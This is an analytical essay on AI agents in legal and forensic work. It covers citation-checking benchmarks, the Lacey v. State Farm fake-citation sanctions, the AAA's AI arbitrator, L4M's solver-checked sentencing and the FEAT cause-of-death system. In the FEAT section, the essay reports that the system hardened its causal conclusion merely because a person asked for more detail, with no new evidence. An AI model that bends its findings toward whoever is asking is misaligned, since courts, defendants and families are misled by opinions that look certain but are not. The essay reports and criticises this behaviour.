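To see what this means for a lawyer, take a brief with 30 citations, of which 8 are bad. That is close to the proportion in the test set and slightly below the one in the *Lacey* brief. Recall gives the number of bad citations found, and dividing that by precision gives the total number of warnings:

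| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bad citations missed, of 8 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The checker with the best F1 score misses more than twice as many bad citations as the GPT-5 agent. F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, but a client can lose a motion if an invented citation is missed, whereas a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. A law firm might reasonably prefer the GPT-5 agent, provided its lawyers check all 17 or so warnings.

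Together, the two checkers would miss about 0.8 of the 8 bad citations on average, allowing for the different difficulty of each type of error. Assuming that they err independently gives a lower estimate of about 0.5, but both are weak on wrong page numbers, of which the GPT-5 agent found 53% and Claude Code only 4%. Any other weaknesses they share would raise the number missed above 0.8.

The balance also depends on the number of errors in the brief. If only 2 of the 30 citations were bad and sound citations set off false alarms at the same rate, the GPT-5 agent would raise about 12 false alarms and find fewer than two errors. Lawyers who receive mostly false warnings may stop taking them seriously.

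*Who Checks the Citations?* concludes that misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect across all systems, but its detailed results show that wrong page numbers were the hardest for five of the six agents. One reason is that free databases often lack the official page numbers. Misrepresented content is still the bigger worry, because it can change the outcome of a case. The GPT-5 agent found every invented case and every mismatched name, but it missed 17% of misrepresented content, and Claude Code missed 34%.

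Many of the false alarms also come from limited access to legal databases. The test included 132 sound citations that couldn't be found in CourtListener, a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinations, and the GPT-5 agent flagged 25%. A tool connected to Westlaw or Lexis might do better on both page numbers and missing cases, but people who represent themselves in court often can't afford one.

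Performance on a real brief could be worse than the calculation suggests. Half of the texts contained two citations or fewer, and the GPT-5 agent still ran out of steps on 30% of them. However, the agent also found more than ten mistakes that human authors had made in the original briefs, such as misspelled case names. It can therefore be useful before a filing, even if it can't replace a lawyer's check.

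### How false citations passed between two law firms

The errors in *Lacey v. State Farm* came from a chain of people and separate AI tools. No software passed output from one tool to the next, so this was not a multi-agent system. But the mistakes spread much as they would through a pipeline, and the lawyers' sworn statements give an unusually complete account of how this happened.

Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief. ABA Journal quotes his statement that these were CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The first two are specialist legal products. It isn't clear which of the three produced the false citations.

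Copeland sent the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and lawyers there used it to write the brief. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, said he trusted the citations because he had worked with Copeland for years. He assumed someone would check the citations before filing but did not confirm this. According to the order, apparently nobody at either firm checked them.

K&L Gates's policy blocked its lawyers from using legal AI tools without training, and neither Keech nor his associate had access to them. The policy did not protect against AI-generated text that came from another firm and looked like a colleague's work.

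Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to settle a dispute over documents, received the brief on 14 April 2025. He looked up some of the cases because he found them persuasive, and couldn't confirm two of them. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon. Within about two hours they sent a corrected version and said that the two references had been "inadvertently included".

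The correction dealt with the two citations Wilner had named but left about half a dozen other AI-generated errors in place. It also introduced a new error, because the replacement quotation from *National Steel Products* was genuine but had the wrong page number. Wilner learned that AI was involved only after he ordered the lawyers to explain under oath. He found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases did not exist.

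Copeland and Keech then each checked every citation. Both still gave page 477 for the *National Steel Products* wording that Wilner had found on page 483, so a careful human check can evidently miss a wrong page number too.

On 5 May Wilner rejected the briefs, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, and denied the plaintiff's motion for the documents she wanted, although he accepted that she was not at fault. He also wrote that the false authorities had nearly ended up in a judicial order, where later readers would have had much more reason to trust them.

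In a multi-agent system, a handover should include where each citation came from and whether anyone has checked it, because the K&L Gates lawyers received an outline without this information. When someone finds one false citation, the system should recheck everything from the same source. The lawyers treated Wilner's two examples as the whole problem when they were only a sample, and an agent instructed to fix the flagged items could easily do the same.

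### The lawyer's duty to verify

In US federal courts, the duty to check citations comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which doesn't mention language models. A lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The lawyer can use an AI system or a colleague's research to prepare the document, but remains responsible for that certification.

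Wilner's order shows how a court may apply this when several people share the work. He criticised Copeland for using AI without telling his colleagues, and the K&L Gates lawyers for not checking what Copeland sent them. Wilner found that their collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith" and considered the flawed correction perhaps the worst part. Because the lawyers had apologised and admitted what happened, he did not penalise them individually.

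Some judges add their own requirements. Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* reports that José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires people to identify AI-generated passages, name the tools they used and certify that they have checked every citation. With such a disclosure, Wilner would have known about the AI tools from the start, provided whoever signed it knew about them.

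The High Court in England took a similar position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), holding that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else, as the K&L Gates lawyers did.

An agent that reports a citation as verified may have confirmed only that the case exists. Before filing, a lawyer therefore needs to open each case, confirm that it supports the sentence citing it, and check that later decisions haven't overturned it. This takes hours for a brief with 30 citations, which reduces the time an AI system saves. If the system links each claim to the exact supporting passage, lawyers can work faster by going straight to it and reading the text around it.

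## Agents that propose legal and administrative decisions

Some systems propose who should win a dispute, whether an insurer must pay for an operation, or how long an offender should spend in prison. They can describe every source correctly and still reach the wrong decision, so checking every citation isn't enough.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it, usually with a binding decision called an award. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers such cases, launched a system that drafts awards. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both parties must agree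 to use it.

The AAA's web page *AI Arbitrator* describes the process:

1. Each party uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and the party confirms or corrects the summary.
2. The system summarises the whole case, including the key issues and a timeline, and both parties can comment.
3. A human arbitrator reviews this material and edits the system's summaries of the key issues.
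4. The system analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
5. The system drafts an award. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, and then signs it.

The first two steps are a good defence against error propagation, because the parties who check the summaries know the dispute well and have opposing interests. But the parties never receive the analyses or the draft award. For example, a subcontractor whose claim depends on whether an email counted as written notice of a delay could correct a summary that omitted the email, but could not respond if the email were dismissed in the analysis as too vague.

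According to the web page, the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), however, the parties consent to have it make "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator then reviews. The software also selects the arbitrator from the AAA's list, although a party can object and get a replacement. The award is due within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments. The arbitrator has to complete the last three steps in that period, which leaves little time to form an independent view before reading the draft.

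It isn't publicly known whether this is a multi-agent system in any meaningful sense. Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's president, called it a "multiagent system" in *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, an interview with McKinsey, which helped build the system. But neither the interview nor the AAA's descriptions explain what the agents do, which models they use or how they are connected, so one model could be carrying out all the steps.

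Little is known about its accuracy either. According to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, and construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during repeated tests. The AAA's descriptions don't include figures on how often the drafts reached the right outcome or how often arbitrators changed that outcome.

The claims about speed are hard to assess too. Before the launch, the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reported 20–25% faster decisions and savings of at least 35%, based on "early testing". The current web page gives nearly the same figures as "early results" but does not state the number of cases. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the original of the Mondaq article, reports a projected 30 to 45 days per case instead of the usual 60 to 75, a much larger reduction of 40–50%. The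 rules give the parties up to 40 business days, or eight weeks, to make and answer their submissions, so the projection depends on parties finishing early. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, mentions a first official case but gives no details.

### Finding the criteria unmet and approving anyway

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) examines a type of error that a human reviewer of draft decisions would need to catch. The task was to decide appeals by patients whose health insurers had refused to authorise treatment, such as neck surgery. Each system received the case file, the insurer's criteria, California's rules and clinical guidelines. It had to uphold the refusal, overturn it fully or in part, or send it back to the insurer because the refusal notice was defective.

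In one case, the insurer required the patient to try drug treatment first. The patient had tried only one drug, for too short a time, and no exception applied, so the refusal should have stood. A single call to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model since superseded, correctly found the criteria unmet but still overturned the refusal. A second baseline, which used one call to plan the evaluation and another to carry it out, made the same error even though its 19,000-character plan identified the unmet criteria. Checking the sources and findings would not have exposed the error, because it occurred in the last step, the decision itself.

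The single call overturned five of the eight refusals that should not have been simply overturned, and the two-call baseline overturned six, even though both had instructions that all four outcomes were equally acceptable. Seck calls this pattern "approval bias". The test does not establish why the model behaves this way.

Seck's own system, Cognitive Core, tries to prevent it by separating the findings from the outcome, or disposition. An orchestrator chooses among nine operations, each with its own instructions and required output format. One operation checks the case against each rule separately. Another weighs the findings and must choose one of the four outcomes, so it can't request human review instead of deciding. A third argues against the proposed outcome. If it finds weaknesses, a fourth considers whether they affect the basis of the decision or merely add pressure, for example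 by repeating a doctor's claim of urgency. Only weaknesses that affect the basis are supposed to reopen the decision.

A further operation then determines how much human review the result needs. Decisions in clear cases can take effect with human review of a sample of about 10%, while others wait for sign-off. The system stores each step in a trace that makes later alterations detectable.

### What eleven cases can show

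The benchmark contained 11 cases. Seck's headline scores don't match the case-by-case results:

| System | Headline score | Correct, from case-by-case results | Errors with no request for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Core | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0 |
| Single call | 6 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 6 |
| Plan, then decide | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 7 |

Cognitive Core was right in four cases that the single call got wrong, and there were no cases where only the single call was right. If the two systems were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur with probability 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%. Against the two-call baseline, the split was five to none, and the probability is about 6%. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

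The evidence is weaker still because Seck chose the cases, from a set of 26, to expose the failures that Cognitive Core was meant to prevent. Seck also designed Cognitive Core's instructions for these appeals around known failures, including approval bias. The baselines used Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout, whereas Cognitive Core's standard configuration uses a more capable model for several operations. If the benchmark used that configuration, the more capable model could explain part of the gap.

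Seck considers the last column of the table more important than accuracy, since a person can still correct an error that the system flags. But the baselines' instructions allowed only the four outcomes and no way to express doubt, so the baselines couldn't flag any of their errors. Cognitive Core held seven of the 11 cases for human review, including both of its errors. Choosing seven cases at random would catch both errors 38% of the time. Cognitive Core was right in the four cases it didn't hold, but with only four cases, the true error rate among such cases could be as high as 53%.

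The challenge caused one of the two errors. A patient had requested surgery at two levels of the neck, and only one level met the criteria. Cognitive Core correctly proposed partial approval, then changed it to full approval after the challenge. A second challenge also failed, so the system referred the case to a person, who would have received the wrong proposal. Elsewhere the paper lists 15 steps for the same case instead of 18, which suggests the system can take different routes on different runs.

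The benchmark is reasonable evidence that approval bias occurs in this model, but it is too small and selective to show that separating the findings, challenge and disposition removes the bias. A useful comparison would be a single model that fills in a list of findings, to which ordinary software applies fixed rules to determine the outcome.

### What a logic solver guarantees

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4M, a system for Chinese criminal law. One agent reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer, and each lists the relevant facts and provisions. A third agent translates both lists into logical constraints, using statutes that a language model has already converted into the same form. Z3, a solver, then checks whether all the constraints can be true together. If they can't, it identifies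 the conflict and the agents revise their work, up to three times. A judge agent then writes the verdict and proposes a sentence.

A simplified version of the Chinese law on drug trafficking shows what the solver contributes. Let *q* be the quantity of methamphetamine in grams and *s* the sentence in months:

- If *q* < 10 and the circumstances are not serious, then *s* ≤ 36.
- If *q* < 10 and the circumstances are serious, then 36 ≤ *s* ≤ 84.
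- If 10 ≤ *q* < 50, then *s* ≥ 84.

Suppose a defendant sold 2 grams in circumstances that were not serious, and an agent proposes a sentence of five years (*s* = 60). The first rule requires *s* ≤ 36, so the solver rejects the proposal. Given these rules and facts, it would reject any sentence above three years, whatever the agent argued.

Suppose the translating agent marks the circumstances as serious because the defendant has an earlier drug conviction. The second rule then applies instead, and the solver accepts five years. Whether an earlier conviction makes the circumstances serious is a legal question, and the agent has settled it by writing "true" instead of "false". The agent can also mistranslate the statute. If it writes the threshold as "more than 10 grams" instead of "10 grams or more", a defendant with exactly 10 grams faces at most three years when the law requires at least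 seven. The solver finds no contradiction in either case. It guarantees that the conclusion follows from the constraints, but it can't check whether the constraints match the statute or the facts.

It also allows any sentence within the permitted range. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a repeat offender had sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug. L4M proposed two years and the court had imposed 14 months, both within the three-year limit.

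The main evaluation used past criminal cases. L4M ran on GPT-4o and o4-mini, and all the models have since been replaced by newer ones. In the table, general provisions are rules that apply across offences, such as those on repeat offending and confession. F1 combines precision and recall, as in the citation tests.

| System | F1, general provisions | F1, provisions on the offence | Average sentencing error | Error when given the right provisions | Valid sentences |
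|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 70% | 24.7 months | 20.5 months | 93.0% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 32% | 28.6 months | 26.4 months | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 70% | 19.6 months | 14.9 months | 64.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24% | 69% | 16.0 months | 16.3 months | 91.0% |
| L4M | 35% | 75% | 17.3 months | 12.1 months | 94.1% |

L4M was the best at selecting provisions, but its precision on general provisions was only 31%, so more than two-thirds of the general provisions it applied were not ones the court had used. The validity check passed 94.1% of its sentences, but it tests only whether a sentence is consistent with the provisions L4M itself selected, so a sentence can pass even when those provisions are wrong.

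When the systems had to find the provisions themselves, Claude 4 Sonnet's sentences were closer to the court's than L4M's were. Chen and colleagues report that removing the solver raised L4M's error from 17.3 to 25.3 months. But all three results for the version without the solver are identical to those of GPT-4o with retrieval, so that version may have lacked the agents as well. Removing only the defence agent raised the error to 20.0 months.

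L4M was also little better than a plain model, DeepSeek-V3, at noticing when a change in the facts made different provisions apply (56.3% against 55.9%). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in extracting facts spread through the system, and that it doesn't yet handle case law or deliberately vague rules, which are common in litigation and arbitration.

### Cheaper decisions and the right to contest them

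The strongest argument for systems that propose decisions is cost. The AAA charges $2,500 per claim, including the arbitrator's fee, which might let a small contractor pursue a valid claim it would otherwise abandon. In the McKinsey interview, McCormack says that 92% of Americans with a civil legal problem can't afford help. She also hopes the AAA will handle ten times its current half a million cases a year. Unless the number of arbitrators also grows, they would have about a tenth as much time for each case, and their sign-off could become a formality.

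Consistency is another possible benefit, since similar claims should not have different results just because different arbitrators heard them. But the lawyer Omer Er warns in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* that training on past awards can entrench old biases and disadvantage new arguments. A bias in the software could affect every draft it produces, rather than only the cases one arbitrator hears.

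The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which it says applies "the same reasoning and analysis" to one party's submissions (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The simulator may encourage a party with a weak claim to settle. It could also let a large contractor revise its submission until the simulated decision is favourable before filing it, which would give the contractor an advantage over an opponent who hasn't done the same.

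Courts have begun to consider how far an arbitrator may rely on AI. On 22 April 2026, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an award in which every legal citation was a hallucination, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to delegate the decision to it. It also stressed that written reasons support trust in the process, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). The question remains open in the United States because a federal court dismissed a similar challenge, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, on jurisdictional grounds, according to Mondaq.

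The Quebec decision may offer little help to someone who loses under the AAA's system. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the issue was whether the arbitrator had followed the procedure the parties chose, and the AAA's parties explicitly choose a preliminary decision by AI. False citations also made the Quebec arbitrator's reliance on AI obvious. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without such mistakes. The AAA's parties can't compare the draft with the final award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed anything. The AAA could investigate reliance on the draft by having a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without it and comparing the outcomes.

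A losing party also has few ways to correct a bad decision. The AAA's rules let the arbitrator fix clerical, typographical and calculation errors after the award, but not reconsider the merits. Courts rarely reconsider the merits either. In the Quebec case, the court held that an arbitrator's error of law was not a ground for annulment, according to Gowling WLG. An award that cites real cases but draws the wrong conclusion from them could therefore stand. Parties can limit this risk by agreeing at the start to make the award non-binding.

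The AAA makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the system's mistakes. But under its rules, the parties agree that neither the arbitrator nor the AAA is liable for anything they do or fail to do in the case. Arbitrators usually have similar protection in ordinary cases, but there they do the reasoning themselves, whereas here the software does much of it. If the arbitrator misses a mistake, the losing party bears the consequences.

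## FEAT: agents that determine the cause of death

A forensic pathologist's opinion can determine whether there is a criminal case at all. It usually comes much earlier than an arbitrator's decision, which resolves a dispute that two parties have already set out. The pathologist must identify the cause of death, the disease or injury that began the sequence of events leading to death. In many countries, they also classify the manner of death as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined.

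Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe FEAT (ForEnsic AgenT), a multi-agent system that drafts cause-of-death opinions from Chinese case files. They believe it is the first system of language model agents for forensic medicine. All their results come from past cases.

### From case file to conclusion

FEAT receives the background of the case, the medical history, the autopsy findings and the toxicology results, all as text. It then works in five stages:

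1. The planner breaks the case into a tree of smaller questions, such as what the toxicology results mean. It keeps the questions most relevant to the cause of death and turns them into instructions.
2. The local solver follows these instructions one at a time. A router agent decides whether a question needs outside information. If it does, a tool agent searches the web, forensic textbooks or medical papers, or consults a medical language model. An executor agent then writes the answer.
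3. The reflection module removes statements that repeat earlier findings or contradict the background of the case. It stores a short summary of the rest in a memory that all the agents share.
4. The global solver looks for gaps in the answers and sends new questions back to the local solver. It then retrieves similar reports by human experts, drafts a long analysis in their style, and revises it if a person comments.
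5. A small model tuned on 6,739 expert reports condenses the analysis into a short conclusion.

DeepSeek-V3 runs the planner, the local solver and the global solver, so these three share its blind spots. GPT-4o-mini runs the memory.

The memory rule removes whatever contradicts the background, which is a sensible defence against hallucinations if the background is right. If the background is wrong, the rule could delete the most important finding in the case. For example, it could remove an agent's finding that the injuries don't fit a fall because a relative said the deceased fell downstairs.

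FEAT can also look things up but can't gather evidence. The National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025) describes a case in which gathering evidence mattered. A 24-year-old man died in a tribal prison in Montana, and the pathologist, Deland Weyrauch, found signs of muscle breakdown, which has many possible causes, including drugs and a struggle against restraints. Weyrauch made phone calls and obtained the prison's video, which showed the man sitting calmly in a restraint chair. He also found an ambulance record in which the man said he had swallowed four bottles of psychiatric medicine in a suicide attempt. Weyrauch concluded that the death was a suicide. FEAT's global solver can send questions back only to agents that have the same file, so without the video and the ambulance record it could at best have warned that evidence was missing.

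### A road accident and a ruptured aorta

Shen and colleagues illustrate the process with a real case. A person with severe high blood pressure and heart disease was in a road accident. The hospital found a broken rib and an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner layer of the body's main artery that lets blood force the layers of the artery wall apart. The aorta later ruptured, and the patient died in hospital. Whether the accident caused the dissection could matter a great deal to anyone accused of causing the accident and to their insurer.

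After a first summary, FEAT listed three gaps to fill. One was the mechanism of an "accident-induced" dissection, so the question already assumed the link between the accident and the dissection that it was supposed to examine. The answer, that an external force may damage the aortic wall, is true in general but isn't evidence about this patient.

In its first full analysis, FEAT identified severe existing disease as the basis of the dissection and the accident injuries as a contributing factor that had accelerated the process. A person then asked for more detail on how the injuries related to the cause of death, but supplied no new evidence. FEAT's revised analysis described the injury as a "precipitating factor". According to the revised analysis, the blow had "likely" changed the pressure in the chest and so helped the dissection to form, and there was "a tangible causal relationship"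 between the accident and the dissection. The short conclusion also calls the injuries a precipitating factor, but without "likely" or any other sign of doubt.

The revised opinion may be right, and a pathologist might agree with it, because a blow to the chest can tear an aorta. But high blood pressure is a common cause of dissection, so the tear could have begun before the accident or even led to it. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about when the tear formed. FEAT instead added a mechanism that would be plausible in almost any accident involving a blow to the chest.

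The trace also appears to contradict itself about the fracture of the left fourth rib. When answering one of its own questions, FEAT provisionally attributed the fracture to resuscitation attempts. In both versions of the full analysis, it attributed the fracture to the accident, and in the second it used the fracture to support its claim that a sudden force had struck the chest. The published trace omits some passages, and these might explain the change. If they don't, the system reached its conclusion with two incompatible accounts of the same injury, despite having a memory designed to keep its findings consistent.

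An expert who becomes more certain should be able to give a reason. Here the only visible reason is that somebody asked for more detail. A lawyer for the injured person's family could make the same request, and a lawyer for the insurer could ask how disease alone explains the death. If FEAT produces a stronger argument for whichever link it is asked about, its opinion partly depends on who asked. Developers could test this by putting both questions to the same draft and comparing the conclusions, but Shen and colleagues report no such test. Anyone who relies on a FEAT opinion would therefore need to see every human comment and earlier draft, as well as the final text.

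### What the similarity score measures

Shen and colleagues collected 7,748 death investigations from six Chinese institutions. With the help of an AI classifier, pathologists selected 5,068 that had complete records and an unambiguous cause in one of 15 categories, such as drowning, poisoning or coronary artery disease. The team used 1,009 of these for testing and the rest for training. The other 2,680 cases, which were less complete or had rarer causes, went only into the training material. The test therefore left out the kinds of case that made up about a third of the collection, and probably many of the most disputed deaths.

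The test cases come from the same six institutions as the training reports, so the results don't show how FEAT would perform at other institutions, despite the paper's claim that it generalises well across regions.

The study compared FEAT with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each working alone with detailed instructions, and with a version of MedAgents, which Zhu and colleagues also audited, with its roles changed to forensic pathologists. Newer models have since replaced all the language models in the comparison, including those FEAT runs on. Across the six institutions, FEAT scored between 83.2% and 91.5% on the long analyses and between 76.5% and 90.0% on the short conclusions. It scored 3.2% higher than the best alternative on the analyses and 10.7% higher on the conclusions. Its lead was significant in 11 of the 15 categories for the analyses and in all 15 for the conclusions.

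These percentages do not refer to the share of causes that FEAT got right. The score measures how closely FEAT's text resembles the original expert's report. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors **a** and **b**, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

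cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|).

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Now compare two possible conclusions about a woman found at the bottom of a staircase:

- The injuries fit an accidental fall and not a push by another person.
- The injuries fit a push by another person and not an accidental fall.

The two sentences contain exactly the same words, so a measure that only counts words would give them a perfect similarity score, even though one of them could send an innocent person to prison. An embedding model also takes account of word order, so its score would probably be lower, but the sentences still share their subject, vocabulary and style.

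A simplified calculation shows how little such a reversal might cost. Suppose that two reports share a component of length 1, which represents everything they have in common. Each also has a component of length *e*, at right angles to the first, which represents the disputed conclusion and points in opposite directions in the two reports. The score is then

(1 − *e*²) ÷ (1 + *e*²).

If *e* is 0.1, the score is 0.98, so reversing the conclusion lowers the score by only two percentage points. That is less than the 3.2% by which FEAT beat the other systems on the long analyses. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but most of the text in a long report describes organs, injuries and test results that neither side disputes.

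The score also favours FEAT because it imitates reports from the same institutions that supplied the reference reports, and its last model was trained on their conclusions. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues gave several models the same long analyses to condense. Word overlap with the expert's conclusion (the ROUGE-1 score, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.47 for ordinary DeepSeek and 0.59 for the tuned version. Similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.84. Since both models received the same analyses, much of the gain may come from using the institutions' usual phrases. Some may come from naming the right cause more often, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

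### Counting correct causes

Shen and colleagues had already sorted their test cases into 15 categories, so they could have counted how often FEAT named the right one. Researchers do this in verbal autopsy, which infers the cause of a death from an interview with relatives. *LAVA* (2025), for example, instructs the model to choose one cause from a fixed list, so each answer is either right or wrong. The model must also hide its reasoning and give a one-sentence rationale, which may be enough for mortality statistics but would be of little use to a defendant.

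In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death analysis?*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 118 real cases from a Chinese government library to GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each working alone. Two senior pathologists graded each report from 1 to 5 against the official opinion, without knowing which model had written it. The accuracy of the conclusions did not differ significantly among the four models. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, run on a local computer, identified the main cause of death in 28 of 30 sampled cases.

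The library is public, so the models' training data may include some of these cases, and 28 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 78% to 99%. Still, this figure is easier to interpret than a similarity score. It also gives reason to ask how much FEAT's agents add, but a comparison of the two papers can't answer that because they used different cases and measures.

Fu and colleagues also checked for hallucinations and found factual errors in 21 to 27 of each main model's reports. That is 18% to 23% of 118 cases, but the paper gives higher percentages, which would fit a total of about 85. In one report, Gemini 2.5 Pro described scrapes on a dead person's thighs, knees and elbow as hot-water scalds, even though the microscopic findings ruled out burns. A report with such an error could still closely resemble the official one in everything else.

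### What the pathologists thought of FEAT's reports

Four forensic pathologists with more than 20 years' experience assessed FEAT in two reviews of 125 test cases each. One was from Hebei Medical University, whose forensic centre had supplied some of the cases.

In the first review, the pathologists compared three reports on each case without knowing their origin: FEAT's own, FEAT's after comments from doctoral students, and the original expert's. FEAT alone often tied with the expert. It did about 2.5% better at avoiding inaccuracies and omissions, but 0.3% worse on bias and potential harm. With the students' comments, FEAT scored 5.4% higher than the expert on measures such as reasoning and use of forensic knowledge.

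If that preference is sound, it makes the similarity score even less meaningful, because the pathologists often preferred a different text to the one FEAT was supposed to resemble. They may also have been rewarding fuller explanations. The students' comments improved FEAT's ratings, and in the aortic dissection case a comment produced a fuller explanation without any new evidence. The review had no group of students working without FEAT, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the students themselves.

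In the second review, the pathologists rated FEAT's unaided reports on their own. They gave the top rating for understanding, adherence to standards, reasoning and the weighing of alternative causes in 77.8% to 85.4% of assessments. But they considered only 33.2% of the reports fully usable and 64.4% partly usable, which leaves 2.4% unusable. Serious inaccuracy, bias and potential for harm were rare, at 0.6% to 4.4% depending on the fault, though that would still mean 60 to 440 reports with each fault in every 10,000.

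"Partly usable" covers both a report that needs a clearer sentence and one that names the wrong cause of death, though only the second could lead to a wrongful conviction. Shen and colleagues attribute the low figure to a need for editing and adaptation to context, but they don't report how many edits would have changed the cause or manner of death. They state that FEAT produces a draft in less than ten minutes, but not how long a pathologist takes to check and correct it. If the pathologist has to reread the whole file before signing off, FEAT may save little time.

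Shen and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as strong support for FEAT's "deployment at a national scale". That conclusion doesn't follow from a similarity score on selected cases, and it's hard to reconcile with the fact that only a third of the reports were ready to use. Later in the paper, they more cautiously acknowledge that FEAT has not met China's legal requirements for court testimony or death certification, that it would need extensive field trials, and that the interactions among its agents may hide subtle flaws.

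A more modest design leaves the conclusion to the doctor. Cal Poly's DxHub, a university innovation centre in California, built a prototype called CODA to help physicians complete death certificates. DxHub's *Using Generative AI to validate causal chain of death* describes the aim as coaching physicians through an unfamiliar task, not replacing their judgement. When a physician enters only an immediate or intermediate cause, such a tool can prompt the physician for what led to it. The developers used more than 12,000 Michigan records with this problem. Completing a certificate is a much narrower task than resolving a disputed death, and the software does less harm if it raises a poor question than if it reaches a wrong conclusion.

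### When more planning made FEAT worse

Shen and colleagues tested some of FEAT's components by changing them one at a time. Removing the tools lowered similarity by an average of 0.020 for the analyses and 0.023 for the conclusions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Increasing the planner's depth from two steps to four raised it by 0.039 and 0.046, respectively. But a fifth step made the results worse in 12 of the 15 categories of death.

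The researchers attribute the lower similarity scores to dividing cases too finely, which adds repetition and lets the reasoning drift from the point. This is consistent with each extra step in a pipeline adding another chance of error. A less worrying explanation is that a longer plan could lower the score by producing correct remarks that the original expert didn't make. Marking the causes of death right or wrong would have distinguished between these explanations.

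None of these experiments removed the reflection module or replaced the agents with a single model that had the same tools and examples. They therefore provide no evidence that the reflection module catches mistakes. Comparing FEAT with MedAgents doesn't show this either, because the MedAgents version lacked the tools, the tuned forensic model and the deeper planning.

### How far a past report can serve as the answer

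Scoring FEAT against past reports assumes that the original experts were right. The National Academies caution that it is sometimes impossible to establish the truth about a death, and that different pathologists can reach different conclusions about the same case. In a recent example, Maryland's attorney general commissioned an audit of deaths in custody after the state's former chief medical examiner, David Fowler, testified in defence of the police officer who killed George Floyd.

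The audit covered 87 people who died unexpectedly during or soon after restraint between 2003 and 2019. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General hired 12 independent pathologists and assigned three at random to each case. At first the reviewers didn't know the person's race or the medical examiner's conclusion. They made their own determinations and then discussed any case on which they disagreed.

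The reviewers disagreed with the medical examiner about the manner of death in 44 of the 87 cases. They judged 48 of the deaths to be homicides, but the medical examiner had classified only 12 of those that way. According to *Maryland audit finds major discrepancies in death classifications* (2025), the reviewers were unanimous on 36 of the deaths they reclassified as homicides and divided two to one on another five. Some of the unanimous verdicts may have begun as disagreements, because the reviewers discussed those cases.

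The medical examiner and the independent reviewers agreed in only 43 of these 87 cases. If a developer had tested a system on these cases using the examiner's conclusions as the correct answers, a system that reasoned as the reviewers did would have scored about 49% and appeared to perform poorly. To score 100%, a system would have had to reproduce all of the examiner's conclusions, including the 44 that the reviewers did not share.

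Correcting the records would help, but according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review*, the medical examiner's office has not changed its certification in any of the 41 disputed cases since the audit appeared in 2025. A model trained on the certificates today would still learn the original answers.

Old reports can also contain diagnoses that the profession has abandoned. In 42 of the 87 cases, the medical examiner's stated cause of death referred to "excited" or "agitated" delirium. The main American association of medical examiners has since withdrawn its support for excited delirium as a diagnosis. A system that retrieves similar past reports, as FEAT does, could bring such a term into a new case, and a check against the background of that case would not reveal the mistake.

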